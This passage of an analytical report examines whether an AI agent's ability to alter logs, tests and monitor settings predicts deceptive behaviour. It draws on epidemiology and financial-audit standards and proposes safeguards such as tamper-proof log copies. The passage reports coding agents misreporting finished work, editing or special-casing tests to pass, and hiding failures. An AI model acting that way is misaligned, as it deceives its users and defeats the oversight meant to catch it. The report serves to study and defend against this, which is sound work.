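Counting incidents per action removes the effect of running time, and comparing agents of the same type removes the effect of the kind of work. Together, these adjustments reduce the ratio from 5.6 to 1. An assessor choosing what to inspect could still use the crude ratio of 5.6, because flagged deployments do have more incidents. But the agent's type and number of actions would sort deployments better, and the ratio would not justify removing an agent's write access.

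The choice of unit matters a lot in real data. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from 20,574 complete sessions with coding agents, which supplied the missing denominator. The agents were built into code editors or ran in a command-line terminal. The researchers used a language model to find breakdowns, points where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did, and confirmed 16,118 of them. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying that a feature worked when it didn't. Tang and colleagues published the figures in the first row below, and the others are approximations calculated from their percentages.

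| | Code-editor agents | Command-line agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Breakdowns per message from the developer | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Breakdowns per session | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Misreports per message from the developer | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| Misreports per session | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Editor agents misreport their work about twice as often per message as command-line agents, but the two kinds are nearly level per session because command-line sessions are longer. Both kinds can usually edit files and run commands, so almost all of these sessions would carry the flag, and the comparison provides no evidence about tamper capacity. It does show how much the choice of unit can change a comparison between two groups of agents. Tang and colleagues caution that the groups also differ in their agents and tasks, and they think only controlled deployments could fully separate these causes.

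Like any record that depends on someone noticing, their data leave out false reports that go undetected. A false report is counted only if the developer recognizes it as false and objects in the chat. Many of the misreports they did find may also be honest mistakes, so the count can overstate deception as well as understate it.

Dividing incidents by the number of actions can also remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. People may give an agent longer tasks because it has write access, and the extra incidents on those tasks are then a consequence of the access. Researchers should therefore report incidents per deployment as well.

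Comparing agents of one type also worsens the shortage of unflagged deployments. If 10% of the 50 unflagged deployments in the survey are coding agents, there are only five to compare with hundreds of flagged ones. If none of the five had an incident, the upper limit on their incident rate would still be 45%. Those five would probably also be unusual, since a company needs a reason to keep a coding agent away from its own tests and logs.

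### A study that would give a usable estimate

Researchers could overcome the shortage of unflagged deployments by creating them. Companies would randomly assign deployments of coding agents that do ordinary work to one of two groups. Agents in one group would keep their usual access. Agents in the other could read the logs, tests and monitor settings but not change them, and would put any new tests in a separate folder for a person to add. All three kinds of evidence need this protection because a deployment is flagged if its agent can edit even one log. Random assignment would make the groups similar, on average, in tasks, models and running time.

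Equal groups also require far fewer deployments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 4.5% to 2.25%, at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 1,000 deployments in each group. A random survey at 95% prevalence would need about 7,500 in total for the same comparison, and it would still confound access with type of work. Detecting a smaller fall, from 4.5% to 3.6%, would take about 7,500 deployments in each group.

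Researchers have to detect incidents at the same rate in both groups. A recorder outside the agents' reach should copy every action and file change as it happens, including edits that an agent later reverses. Reviewers should judge from these copies whether the agent hid or falsified anything, without knowing the agent's group. They should also examine a random share of the deployments that raised no alarm. Researchers could secretly add sessions with known falsified reports to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch from each group. If reviewers catch 40% in both, the risk ratio stays correct, though each group would have to grow from about 1,000 deployments to about 2,600.

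Such a trial would show whether tamper capacity raises risk. Researchers would need a second sample, with the same recorder and the same reviewers, to find out whether the flag separates real deployments, where companies choose who gets access. They should pick equal numbers of flagged and unflagged deployments, then weight the results by the flag's true prevalence. If the risk in that sample were 4.5% with the flag and 2.25% without it, and 95% of all deployments were flagged, the positive likelihood ratio would be 1.03 and the negative likelihood ratio 0.50.

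AI developers are in the best position to run both parts because they already hold internal monitoring data. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and private information, but each could withdraw without public notice and remove details about itself. If companies with bad results could do the same here, the published estimate would be too low. Participants should therefore commit, before the first deployment starts, to publishing the counts from both groups.

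## Why a cause shared by nearly all deployments still matters

Even if a trial of this kind showed that tamper capacity makes agents more likely to deceive, the flag would still be a poor guide to which deployments to inspect, because nearly all of them have it. The same problem occurs in epidemiology, where a cause can produce most cases of a disease and still hardly distinguish the people who fall ill from those who don't.

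### Rose's argument

The standard account is *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, which distinguishes the question of why some people in a population fall ill from the question of why the population has the rate of illness it has. Researchers usually approach the first question by comparing sick people with healthy ones, which works only if the two groups differ in what they have been exposed to. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, Rose argued, such comparisons would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Only inherited susceptibility would then determine which smokers fell ill, but smoking would still be the reason the disease was so common.

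Rose's real example was soft drinking water, which is low in minerals such as calcium and magnesium. The data came from *British Regional Heart Study* (Pocock, Shaper and colleagues, 1980), which compared 253 British towns. Death rates from stroke and heart disease varied twofold, with the highest in the west of Scotland and the lowest in south-east England. Within Scotland, Rose saw no relation between a town's death rate and the softness of its water, because all the water there is soft. He wrote that comparing Scottish patients with their healthy neighbours would have been futile. Across Britain the relation was strong (a correlation of −0.67), with lower death rates where the water was harder.

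The example's logic is stronger than its medical evidence. Bykowska-Derda, Spychala and colleagues (2023), in *The Relationship between Mortality from Cardiovascular Diseases and Total Drinking Water Hardness*, reviewed 25 studies, of which 17 linked harder water to fewer deaths, but all were observational. Later work on the same British project, Morris, Walker and colleagues' *Hard drinking water does not protect against cardiovascular disease*, reached the opposite conclusion. Comparing different populations can reveal an association that is invisible within a uniform one, but Scottish and English towns differ in much more than their water. Comparing today's agents with those of a few years ago raises the same problem, because the older agents were less capable and fewer of them had write access.

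Smoking is a firmer case. *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot's commentary on Rose's paper, gives figures from a study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer deaths, because most smokers die of something else. Yet 95% of those who died of lung cancer were smokers.

Rose's reasoning applies to the coding experiments. All three Claude models in Ghosh's tests could edit the test files, so comparing cheating runs with honest ones would show the effect of the model but not of the access. The argument is strictest for a necessary cause, one without which the outcome can't occur, and tamper capacity doesn't quite qualify because an agent can lie about its results without changing a file.

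### Protecting the few or changing things for everyone

Each of Rose's two questions has a matching prevention strategy. In the high-risk strategy, doctors find the people most likely to fall ill and protect them. In the population strategy, a government or health service reduces the cause for everyone, for instance by cleaning the air.

Rose credited the high-risk strategy with fitting treatment to the individual, motivating both patient and doctor, and directing scarce resources to where they do the most good. But according to *Distribution of Major Health Risks*, a study of the worldwide burden of disease, the strategy depends on adequate power to predict who will fall ill and on continued, expensive screening. A saturated tamper flag has a positive likelihood ratio of only 1.05, so it lacks adequate power to predict which deployments are risky.

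Even when a factor predicts risk well, most cases can occur outside the high-risk group. Rose illustrated this with Down's syndrome, which is far more common among the babies of older mothers. Women of 40 and over had about 1% of the births and 13% of the affected babies. Women under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000, but they had 78% of the births and so about half of the affected babies.

The population strategy has its own weakness, which Rose called the prevention paradox. A measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part, because most of them would have been fine anyway. He thought the two strategies seldom compete, but that finding and controlling the causes of the overall rate should come first.

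### The share of risky deployments due to access

The usual measure of how much a cause contributes to the overall rate is the population attributable fraction. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines it as the average risk in the whole population minus the risk among the unexposed, divided by the average risk. In the running example, 4.5% of deployments with the flag are risky and 0.125% of those without it. At 95% prevalence:

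average risk = 0.95 × 4.5% + 0.05 × 0.125% = 4.281%

share due to access = (4.281% − 0.125%) / 4.281% = 97.1%

Of the 10,000 deployments, 428 are risky. If none had tamper capacity, and all had the lower risk, about 12 would be. The remaining 416 or so are risky because of their access. The same calculation at other levels of prevalence gives:

| Flag prevalence | Positive likelihood ratio | Risky deployments | Due to access | Share due to access |
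|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 4.66 | 100 | 87.5 | 87.5% |
| 50% | 1.99 | 231 | 219 | 94.6% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 363 | 350 | 96.6% |
| 95% | 1.05 | 428 | 416 | 97.1% |
| 99% | 1.01 | 446 | 433 | 97.2% |

As more agents gain the access needed to tamper, the flag becomes worse at picking out risky deployments, even though that access accounts for more of them.

All of this assumes that the link between access and risk is causal, and the formula can't check that. In the earlier example where access spread without adding any risk, 1% of all deployments were risky, and so were 0.2% of those without the flag. The formula would put 80% of the risky deployments down to access:

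(1% − 0.2%) / 1% = 80%

The true share is zero, because harder tasks produced the whole difference.

The 97% also rests on invented risks, and the experiments suggest that real shares vary widely between models. At 95% prevalence, the cheating rates estimated earlier with and without write access to the tests imply that access would account for about 71% of Qwen3-235B's cheating, about 9% of Mistral Large 3's and none of Claude Sonnet 5.5's. An assessor couldn't learn these shares from the positive likelihood ratio, which would be between 1 and 1.04 for all three models.

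When one cause is responsible for 97% of cases, other causes can still be responsible for more than 3%, because the shares can add up to more than 100%. *The causal pie model* illustrates this with a household lamp, which needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. The lamp goes out if any one is removed, so each is 100% responsible for the light, and together they make 500%. Similarly, an agent deletes a log entry to hide a failure only if it has the access, the failure occurs and the model has the propensity to hide it. People could prevent the deletion by removing any of the three, so the model's propensity still matters even if access is responsible for nearly all such cases.

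The share is also easy to inflate. Levine notes that if researchers counted being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer, they could attribute every case to it and learn nothing. Likewise, if a checklist flagged every agent able to produce text, every case of deception could be attributed to that flag. Her main complaint, though, is that people calculate these shares without asking what could be done to reduce the risk. Removing all write access would reduce it, but most coding agents could then no longer do their jobs. Realistic measures let the agent keep its shell and protect the evidence instead, and they would probably remove only part of the 97%.

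### How auditors treat a power that every manager has

Financial auditors have long dealt with a risk factor that is present in every company they audit. Managers can usually get around a company's controls, such as the rule that two people must approve a large payment, because they run those controls. Auditors call this management override. It can let a manager falsify the accounts while every safeguard appears to be working.

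The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the rules that auditors follow in more than 130 jurisdictions. Its rule on fraud is International Standard on Auditing 240, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) reproduces in full. The level of override risk differs from one company to another, according to the standard, but "the risk is nevertheless present in all entities". Auditors must therefore carry out certain procedures in every audit, however low they judge the risk to be:

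- They test journal entries, the individual records that make up a company's accounts. They ask the staff involved about unusual activity, obtain evidence that the list of entries is complete, and examine entries made at the end of the period. They also decide whether to test entries from the rest of the year.
- They review accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, for signs that managers have leaned in a convenient direction. Part of this is to look back at how earlier estimates turned out.
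- They examine large transactions that fall outside the company's normal business and ask whether there was a good commercial reason for them.

ICAEW's *Addressing the risk of management override in an ISA (UK) audit* (2018), a guide from the English and Welsh accountants' institute, lists what auditors look for in the first of these. Suspicious entries may come from people who don't normally make them, go to rarely used accounts, consist of round numbers, or be made with little explanation after the books have closed.

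The procedures are a minimum. If an auditor finds that managers' bonuses depend on profit, for example, the standard requires further work on the figures that a manager might distort, perhaps by leaving out expenses. Auditors combine Rose's two strategies by doing some work in every audit, because managers at every company can manipulate the accounts, and doing more where they see a particular motive.

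ICAEW's guide describes an older British version of the standard with much the same core procedures. The IAASB's 16 members approved the revision unanimously in March 2025, and it applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For a company whose year starts in January, the 2027 audit will be the first under the revision. The British regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, has set the same date for its new edition, *ISA (UK) 240*.

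Some respondents had asked the IAASB whether the risk of managers overriding controls belonged to particular figures or to the accounts as a whole. *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), written by the board's staff, explains that the board's main decision on override was to assign the risk to the accounts as a whole, because a manager who can override controls can often affect many figures at once. Auditors must still consider which figures are most exposed. The board also added a final check of whether the auditors' view of the fraud risks still holds and whether they have enough evidence.

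### From a useless filter to a common duty

Managers at every audit client can override controls, so auditors test journal entries at all of them, even though this risk does not help them tell clients apart. Similarly, when nearly all deployments are flagged as able to tamper, the flag can support a duty that applies to every deployment, but it is useless for choosing which ones to inspect.

The arithmetic supports this if access really does cause the risk. Suppose that copying each agent's logs to a server it can't write to prevents half of the risky cases that access produces. For one flagged deployment, the reduction in risk is:

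0.5 × (4.5% − 0.125%) = 2.19%

That is one risky deployment prevented for every 46 protected, whether 20% of all deployments carry the flag or 95%. The flag's prevalence affects what an assessor can learn from it about how a deployment compares with others, but not how much the safeguard reduces that deployment's risk.

Protecting every deployment, flagged or not, becomes more efficient as the flag becomes more common. When 20% of deployments can tamper, protecting all 10,000 would prevent one risky case for every 229 protected, because 8,000 of them can't tamper. When 95% can tamper, it would prevent one for every 48, which is almost as good as protecting only flagged deployments. Once the flag is nearly universal, a company can apply the safeguard by default and skip assessing which deployments need it.

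Such a duty could include checks modeled on the audit procedures. Auditors check that the list of journal entries is complete, and the equivalent for an agent is to compare its log with a copy it can't reach, since a deleted entry can't appear in a sample of the remaining ones. For tests, the evaluator can restore the approved versions before scoring, as Zhong and colleagues did in their read-only condition. A reviewer can also check a sample of the agent's earlier reports to see whether the work it called finished was actually finished.

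### Costs, routine and motive

Universal duties mostly burden people who would never have had a problem. *Combating Disease Mongering* (2006) complains that enthusiasts for the population strategy forgot Rose's own warnings that everyone bears the side effects and each person has only a small chance of benefiting. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026) notes that such measures may also win weak public support for the same reason. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* (2020) argues, in discussing smoking, that when many cases come from an identifiable high-risk group, concentrating on that group can be more efficient.

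If a finer measure than the flag could place 80% of the preventable cases in a tenth of the deployments, log copying would prevent one case for every 6 deployments protected in that tenth and one for every 217 in the rest. Expensive safeguards, such as having a person read the whole record, should then go to that tenth. A cheap safeguard may still be worth having everywhere. In the running example at 95% prevalence, log copying for all deployments is worthwhile if it costs less per deployment than about 2% of the average harm from a risky deployment. That threshold would be 0.02% if the true risks were a hundred times lower.

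Some safeguards impose so little burden that they are worth adopting. For instance, making tests read-only didn't hinder agents on ordinary tasks in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. Many deployments also share the same software, so its vendor can protect them all with a single change, much as Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans.

Auditors have also faced the complaint about cost. According to IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), the revised standard covers companies of every size but includes guidance on doing less elaborate work for simpler ones. Respondents to the draft objected to following up every allegation of fraud, including baseless ones. The board now lets auditors drop a matter once they understand it well enough to call it "clearly inconsequential".

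Rose was fairly relaxed about removing a harmful exposure, such as air pollution, but wanted proof of safety before anyone added a new protective treatment for a whole population. He cited a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol drug that seemed to have killed more people than it saved, even though its fatal complications affected only about one user in 1,000 a year. By that standard, ending an agent's needless permission to delete its own logs requires little evidence, but adding a monitor that can interrupt every agent's work requires more.

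People can also become less careful as a duty becomes routine. Anthropic's testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session than early on, so requiring a person to approve every change could produce many approvals and little scrutiny. Auditors worry about a related problem, which is that staff who know the usual tests are better placed to hide fraud. Auditors must therefore make part of their work unpredictable, for example by visiting a site unannounced or changing how they pick samples. ICAEW adds that auditors shouldn't reveal too much of their plan, because the managers they brief may be committing the fraud.

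Deployers can copy logs, which takes no one's attention and stays equally effective over time. People can then spend their limited attention on inspections at random times, which can be chosen without a flag. Neither measure is a guarantee. Auditors already had to carry out override procedures when the IAASB revised its standard after a series of corporate failures.

The comparison with managers is weakest on motive. Managers who falsify accounts typically want something, such as a bonus, a loan or a rising share price, and auditors can look for such motives. Managers can also expect punishment if caught, and the auditing standard depends on that threat to deter fraud. An AI agent draws no salary and can't go to prison. A critic could conclude that agents have no reason to cheat, or that the threat of an audit won't stop them.

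The first conclusion doesn't fit the evidence, since agents in the coding experiments cheated with nothing personal to gain. The second is partly right. Telling Sonnet 5.5 that someone would review its work reduced its cheating, but a plain instruction not to special-case tests reduced it further. Duties on agents should therefore rely on protecting the evidence and detecting changes to it, with deterrence as an extra safeguard at most. The companies that build and deploy the agents can still be punished, so the legal duty belongs with them.

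Two other differences make the case for a common duty stronger for agents than for managers. First, a company's managers are separate people, whereas thousands of deployments may run the same model, so a tendency to hide failures would appear in all of them. Second, managers are in charge of the system that is supposed to control them, which is why ICAEW considers it virtually impossible to prevent override completely. Auditors can only check whether managers have misused that power. A deployer decides what an agent can write to, and so can often remove the dangerous part of its access.

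## What a saturated flag does inside a combined risk score

Even if a company protects the logs and tests of every deployment, its staff must still decide which deployments to inspect closely. An assessor may base that choice on a score that combines the tamper flag with the other three conditions on the checklist: goal conflict, private information and evaluation awareness. Once nearly every deployment carries the tamper flag, its effect depends on how the assessor combines the conditions. The flag does no harm under some rules but more than doubles the number of alarms under others.

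### Counting conditions

The simplest score gives one point for each condition a deployment meets. If every deployment has tamper capacity, the flag adds one point to every score. The ranking doesn't change, and an assessor who inspects the 500 highest-scoring deployments picks the same ones as without the flag. Giving the flag more weight doesn't change the ranking either, because a flag worth five points adds five to every score. At 95% prevalence, the flag can affect the order of only the 9.5% of pairs in which one deployment has it and the other doesn't.

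Fixed thresholds are much more sensitive. Suppose that each of the four conditions is present in 20% of deployments, independently of the others, and that the assessor raises an alarm at two or more. The chance that a deployment has none of the four is 0.8⁴, or 0.4096. The chance that it has exactly one is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³, which also happens to be 0.4096. The rest set off the alarm:

1 − 0.4096 − 0.4096 = 18.1%

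Now let tamper capacity rise to 95% while the other three conditions stay at 20%. A deployment with tamper capacity needs only one of the other three to set off the alarm, and 48.8% have at least one. A deployment without it needs two of the three, and 10.4% have them:

0.95 × 48.8% + 0.05 × 10.4% = 46.9%

Among 10,000 deployments, the number of alarms rises from 1,808 to 4,688. All the new ones come from deployments with exactly one of the other conditions. The same steps give the shares for other thresholds:

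| Alarm at | Tamper capacity in 20% | Tamper capacity in 95% |
|---|---:|---:|
| One or more conditions | 59.0% | 97.4% |
| Two or more | 18.1% | 46.9% |
| Three or more | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| All four | 0.16% | 0.76% |

An assessor can't restore the old workload by moving the threshold, because the choice is now between flagging 47% of deployments and flagging 10%. Other conditions may also become more common. If private information also reached 95%, an alarm set at two or more conditions would go off for 94% of all deployments.

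If access adds risk, many of those deployments are more dangerous than they were, but an alarm that goes off for nearly half of all deployments is little help in deciding which ones to review first.

The loss is easiest to see if access adds no risk. Suppose each of the four conditions starts out as informative as the tamper flag in the running example, present in 90% of risky deployments and 19.3% of safe ones, and the conditions are independent within each group. An alarm that requires at least two conditions then has a positive likelihood ratio of 5.9, which falls to 2.2 when tamper capacity spreads to 95% of deployments. Raising the threshold to three conditions increases the ratio to 10.5, and the alarm still catches 97% of risky deployments. Dropping the tamper flag and requiring two of the other three conditions works about as well, with a ratio of 10.0. Real conditions are probably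 less informative, so the absolute figures here are too optimistic.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises AI developers to judge whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial by comparing it with an appropriate base case. The advice is about whole models, but it also suits a score for deployments. An agent with write access gets no extra points for that access if the base case is a typical deployment today, but gets the full amount if the base case is an agent without write access. Today's typical deployment is the better base case for choosing what to inspect, and the agent without write access is better for deciding whether the overall risk is acceptable.

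### Requiring every condition

Some assessors may raise an alarm only when all four conditions are present. Almost every deployment meets a saturated flag's condition, so the alarm then depends almost entirely on the other three. In the example, 0.8% of deployments meet those three, and 0.76% set off the alarm. That is nearly five times the original share, but still only 76 deployments in 10,000.

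The survey *AI Deception* similarly describes the origin of deception as "Incentive Foundation × Capability × Trigger". The incentive comes from training, for instance rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour. Capability covers perceiving the situation, planning and carrying out the plan. Triggers include gaps in supervision and pressure from the environment. The survey treats tool access as part of capability and suggests restricting it to the minimum an agent needs. If nearly all agents have enough capability, differences in their risk of deception come from incentives and triggers, even though each act of deception still depends on capability.

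A rule that requires every condition to be met misses many risky deployments. With the sensitivities assumed above, it would catch 0.9⁴, or 66%, of them before access spread and 72% afterwards, because fewer risky deployments would lack the tamper flag.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

A more careful assessor would start with the odds of risk across all deployments and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each condition. This applies Bayes' rule once per condition, and it is correct if the conditions are independent among risky deployments and among safe ones. A saturated tamper flag multiplies the odds by about 1.05 if access adds risk and 1.04 if it doesn't, so it hardly changes them.

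The danger is an old ratio. If the assessor estimated 4.66 when 20% of deployments had the flag and still uses it at 95%, the factor is about 4.4 times too large for nearly every deployment. How wrong the final estimate is also depends on the base rate:

| Flagged deployment, at 95% prevalence | Access adds risk | Access adds no risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base rate now | 4.3% | 1% |
| True risk with the flag | 4.5% | 1.04% |
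| Estimate with the old ratio and the new base rate | 17.3% | 4.5% |
| Estimate with the old ratio and the old base rate | 4.5% | 4.5% |

In the first column, an assessor who updates nothing gets the right answer. The old base rate is too low and the old ratio too high, and the two errors cancel because the risk of a flagged deployment hasn't changed. Updating only the base rate makes the estimate almost four times too high. In the second column, the old ratio gives 4.5% in both cases because the base rate didn't change. The assessor should therefore estimate both figures from the same period.

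Errors of this size can change which deployments get inspected. Suppose that access adds no risk, that the company inspects every deployment with an estimated risk above 10%, and that a deployment has one other condition with a ratio of 4.66. Its true risk is 4.7%, but the estimate using the old tamper ratio is 18%, so the company inspects it.

An assessor without new data can set the tamper flag's positive likelihood ratio to 1 and lose very little accuracy, as long as risky deployments are rare. The few deployments without the flag still need their own estimate.

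Multiplying the ratios also counts the same evidence twice when conditions occur together. A shell lets an agent read and change thousands of files that its user hasn't seen, so a shell alone can meet both the private-information and tamper-capacity conditions. If the two conditions always occurred together and each had a ratio of 4.66, the product would be 21.8, even though the second condition added no information. A re-estimated ratio near 1 would prevent most of this error.

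### When access matters only under a goal conflict

Adding or multiplying risk factors treats tamper capacity as equally informative in every deployment. It may matter only where there is a goal conflict, because an agent that can pass its tests honestly gains little by weakening them. The coding experiments loosely fit this pattern. Agents almost never edited tests to their advantage on clear, solvable problems, but some often did on impossible ones. The models and tasks also differed, so goal conflict may not explain the whole difference.

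If there is an interaction of this kind, the assessor needs the flag's likelihood ratio among deployments with a goal conflict:

share flagged among risky deployments with a conflict / share flagged among safe deployments with a conflict

This ratio can be much more useful than the overall one, but only if the flag is less common where goals conflict. In this invented example, 4,000 of 100,000 deployments have a goal conflict. Among those 4,000, 10% of the deployments with tamper capacity are risky, compared with 1% of those without it. Among the other 96,000, 0.125% are risky with or without it.

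In the first column, companies grant write access without regard to goal conflict. In the second, they withhold it from most agents with a goal conflict, such as an agent that a supplier provides to check the supplier's own invoices.

| | Access spread evenly | Access mostly withheld under conflict |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flag prevalence, all deployments | 95% | 95% |
| Flag prevalence, goal conflict only | 95% | 20% |
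| Risky with the flag, goal conflict only | 380 of 3,800 | 80 of 800 |
| Risky without the flag, goal conflict only | 2 of 200 | 32 of 3,200 |
| Positive likelihood ratio, goal conflict only | 1.05 | 3.86 |
| Negative likelihood ratio, goal conflict only | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Positive likelihood ratio, all deployments | 1.04 | 0.90 |

Tamper capacity multiplies the risk of a deployment with goal conflict tenfold in both columns. When access is spread evenly, the flag is as saturated among these deployments as everywhere else, so looking only at them doesn't restore its ability to separate risky deployments from safe ones. An alarm that requires both goal conflict and tamper capacity has a likelihood ratio of 22.0 across all deployments, compared with 20.9 for goal conflict alone.

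The flag discriminates well again in the second column. Requiring both the flag and goal conflict gives a ratio of 48, compared with 12 for goal conflict alone, but catches only 34% of risky deployments instead of 48%. An assessor who did not separate the conflicted deployments from the rest would see an overall ratio of 0.90 and might mistake the flag for a weak sign of safety.

The small share of deployments without the flag limits how often the second situation can arise. If 20% of deployments have a goal conflict, as in the counting example, and only 5% of all deployments lack the flag, then at least 75% of the conflicted deployments must have it. Seeing the flag could then raise a conflicted deployment's estimated risk by at most a third. The interaction can restore much discriminating power only if goal conflicts are rare and companies deliberately restrict access where they occur.

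Goal conflict is also harder to check than a permission, because it may arise partway through a task. Researchers could test how goal conflict and write access interact by giving the same agent tasks with and without a conflict, each with and without write access. Zhong and colleagues varied access on impossible tasks, which covers half of that design.

### Agent access in three official frameworks

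Published frameworks rely on agent access without settling how to combine it with other factors. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, discusses access under loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), named two key requirements for such scenarios: much greater capabilities, and the use of those capabilities to undermine control. The 2026 edition also gives the deployment environment a large role and picks out three features of it:

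- Criticality is the importance of the systems the agent works with, such as energy grids or financial systems.
- Access covers the resources and channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection or cloud computing.
- Permissions are its authorisations for particular actions, such as running code or making payments.

Bengio and colleagues describe these features by kind but give no scale for them. They contrast an agent that can use cloud infrastructure, and so might copy itself, with a customer service chatbot that can't, which implies that some kinds of access matter more than others. They also separate access from permissions, which is useful for assessing tamper capacity because an agent may be able to reach a log server without permission to delete anything on it.

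They offer no formula for combining the features, and their remit excludes policy recommendations. They caution that capabilities may interact in poorly understood ways, which makes it hard to tell when a system has crossed a threshold. The loss-of-control chapter lists what has changed since the previous edition, but it has no weights or ratios to re-estimate.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is closer to a working procedure. AI model developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the most advanced models and lists "access to tools" among the possible sources of systemic risk. The same idea appears in the Act itself,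 in *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu).

The entry has no levels, so a developer could answer it yes or no. The answer will nearly always be yes for a leading model, because customers use it in many kinds of agent. The chapter assesses models, so one answer may have to cover thousands of deployments with different permissions. The chapter defines a risk source as something that may act alone or in combination with other factors, which allows for interaction with a goal conflict.

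Saturation is less of a problem in the Code's rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Developers must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and may add its propensities and other measures. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. A yes-or-no tamper flag could not meet this requirement on its own once a model is flagged, because it has no higher value. The requirement doesn't apply to the list of risk sources, and developers don't have to include access in the tiers.

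The Code also has the firmest timetable of the three. Developers must reassess their whole safety framework at least every 12 months and consider how they expect people to use their models over the next 12 months. If access to additional tools undermines the case that a model's risks are acceptable, the developer must update its report on that model. The most capable models need a new report every six months unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed.

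These triggers mostly concern changes to a developer's own models and their use. They don't clearly require anyone to check whether a risk factor still separates deployments. The experts who led the drafting also wanted the chapter itself reviewed regularly, for example every two years, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Singapore's framework is the only one of the three written specifically for agents. The country's digital ministry announced the first version in January, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government agency IMDA, dates from May and was updated in June. It treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists factors that affect each.

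Most of the framework's access factors are yes-or-no questions: whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether it can reach external systems, and whether it can modify data or only read it. Elsewhere the framework grades access, from a sandbox to the organisation's internal systems to external ones, and human involvement, from approving every action to observing. An organisation that copied only the yes-or-no questions into a score would lose those distinctions.

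IMDA places write access under impact, because an agent that can only read a database can't damage it. For deception, write access may also affect likelihood, since an agent that can write to a log may be more likely to hide something. Suppose an organisation multiplies a likelihood score by an impact score, and write access doubles the impact score of nearly every agent. The ranking of agents would barely change, but many would cross a fixed threshold between "medium" and "high" risk, as in the counting example.

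The agency calls the framework a living document and revised it after feedback from more than 60 companies. The main change to risk assessment was to add factors, including system complexity and the use of agents from outside suppliers. Adding factors can make an assessment more complete, but it also raises the number of alarms when the score is a simple count. A fifth independent condition present in 20% of deployments would raise the original share of deployments with two or more conditions from 18% to 26%, even if no condition became more common.

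One of IMDA's case studies describes a score that doesn't depend on access. Dayos, a company that automates office software, uses an agent to handle all its internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into a tier that the agent handles without an engineer, with a sample audited every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent acts. The remaining 10%, including security changes, form the highest-risk tier. Because the same agent receives every request, checking for write access would probably give the same result each time, while Dayos's three criteria distinguish a password reset from a security change.

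## Replacing the yes-or-no flag with graded measures

An assessor can recover some ability to distinguish risky deployments from safer ones by recording how much of the evidence an agent can alter and whether anyone would notice. Two coding agents may both get the tamper flag even though one can edit only the tests in its project folder and the other can also rewrite its own log and turn off the monitor that reads it.

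### What an assessor can grade

Tamper capacity has at least four parts that vary between deployments:

| Part | Levels, from least to most capacity | How to establish the level |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | No records; working files and tests; the agent's own log; central logs; monitor settings | Log in with the agent's credentials and try to change a dummy version of each record |
| Approval | A person approves every change; a person approves some changes; nobody does | Read the settings, then plant some bad changes and count how many the reviewer rejects |
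| Isolation | A sandbox with no open network; a container or virtual machine with some network access; the user's own machine | From inside, try to write outside the project folder and connect to the log server |
| Independent copy | A copy that the agent can't reach and someone compares; a copy that nobody compares; no copy | Change a dummy log entry and see whether anyone reports it |

Reach is the measure closest to the old yes-or-no flag. Pirch and colleagues report that most agents keep a simple text log that malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite. Operating systems protect their logs better. For example, they can mark a file so that programs can add lines but not change old ones, and an assessor can check for that mark.

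The test should also cover indirect routes to tampering. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes coding agents that help scientists run computing jobs. They can edit the user's project and data folders without approval, but need it to write anywhere else in the home directory, because an agent that could edit its own configuration might change its own permissions. An agent that can do this should be graded on everything it could then reach.

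For approval, *Recursive Governance* (2026) has a five-step scale:

1. A person approves every action.
2. Actions go ahead after a delay unless a person intervenes.
3. A person reviews the logs once a day.
4. Only exceptions reach a person.
5. Nobody reviews individual actions.

The third step depends on the logs. A daily review may be little better than none if the agent can rewrite its log, so an assessor can't grade approval without knowing what the agent can tamper with.

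Isolation limits reach but doesn't replace it as a measure, since a sandboxed agent can usually still edit the project's tests.

The evidence on independent copies is the most detailed. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades a log's protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. In a hash chain, each entry contains a short fingerprint of the previous one, so a change to an old entry can be detected. A signature lets an outsider check the entries without relying on the system that produced them. Only two of the approaches the paper surveys had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

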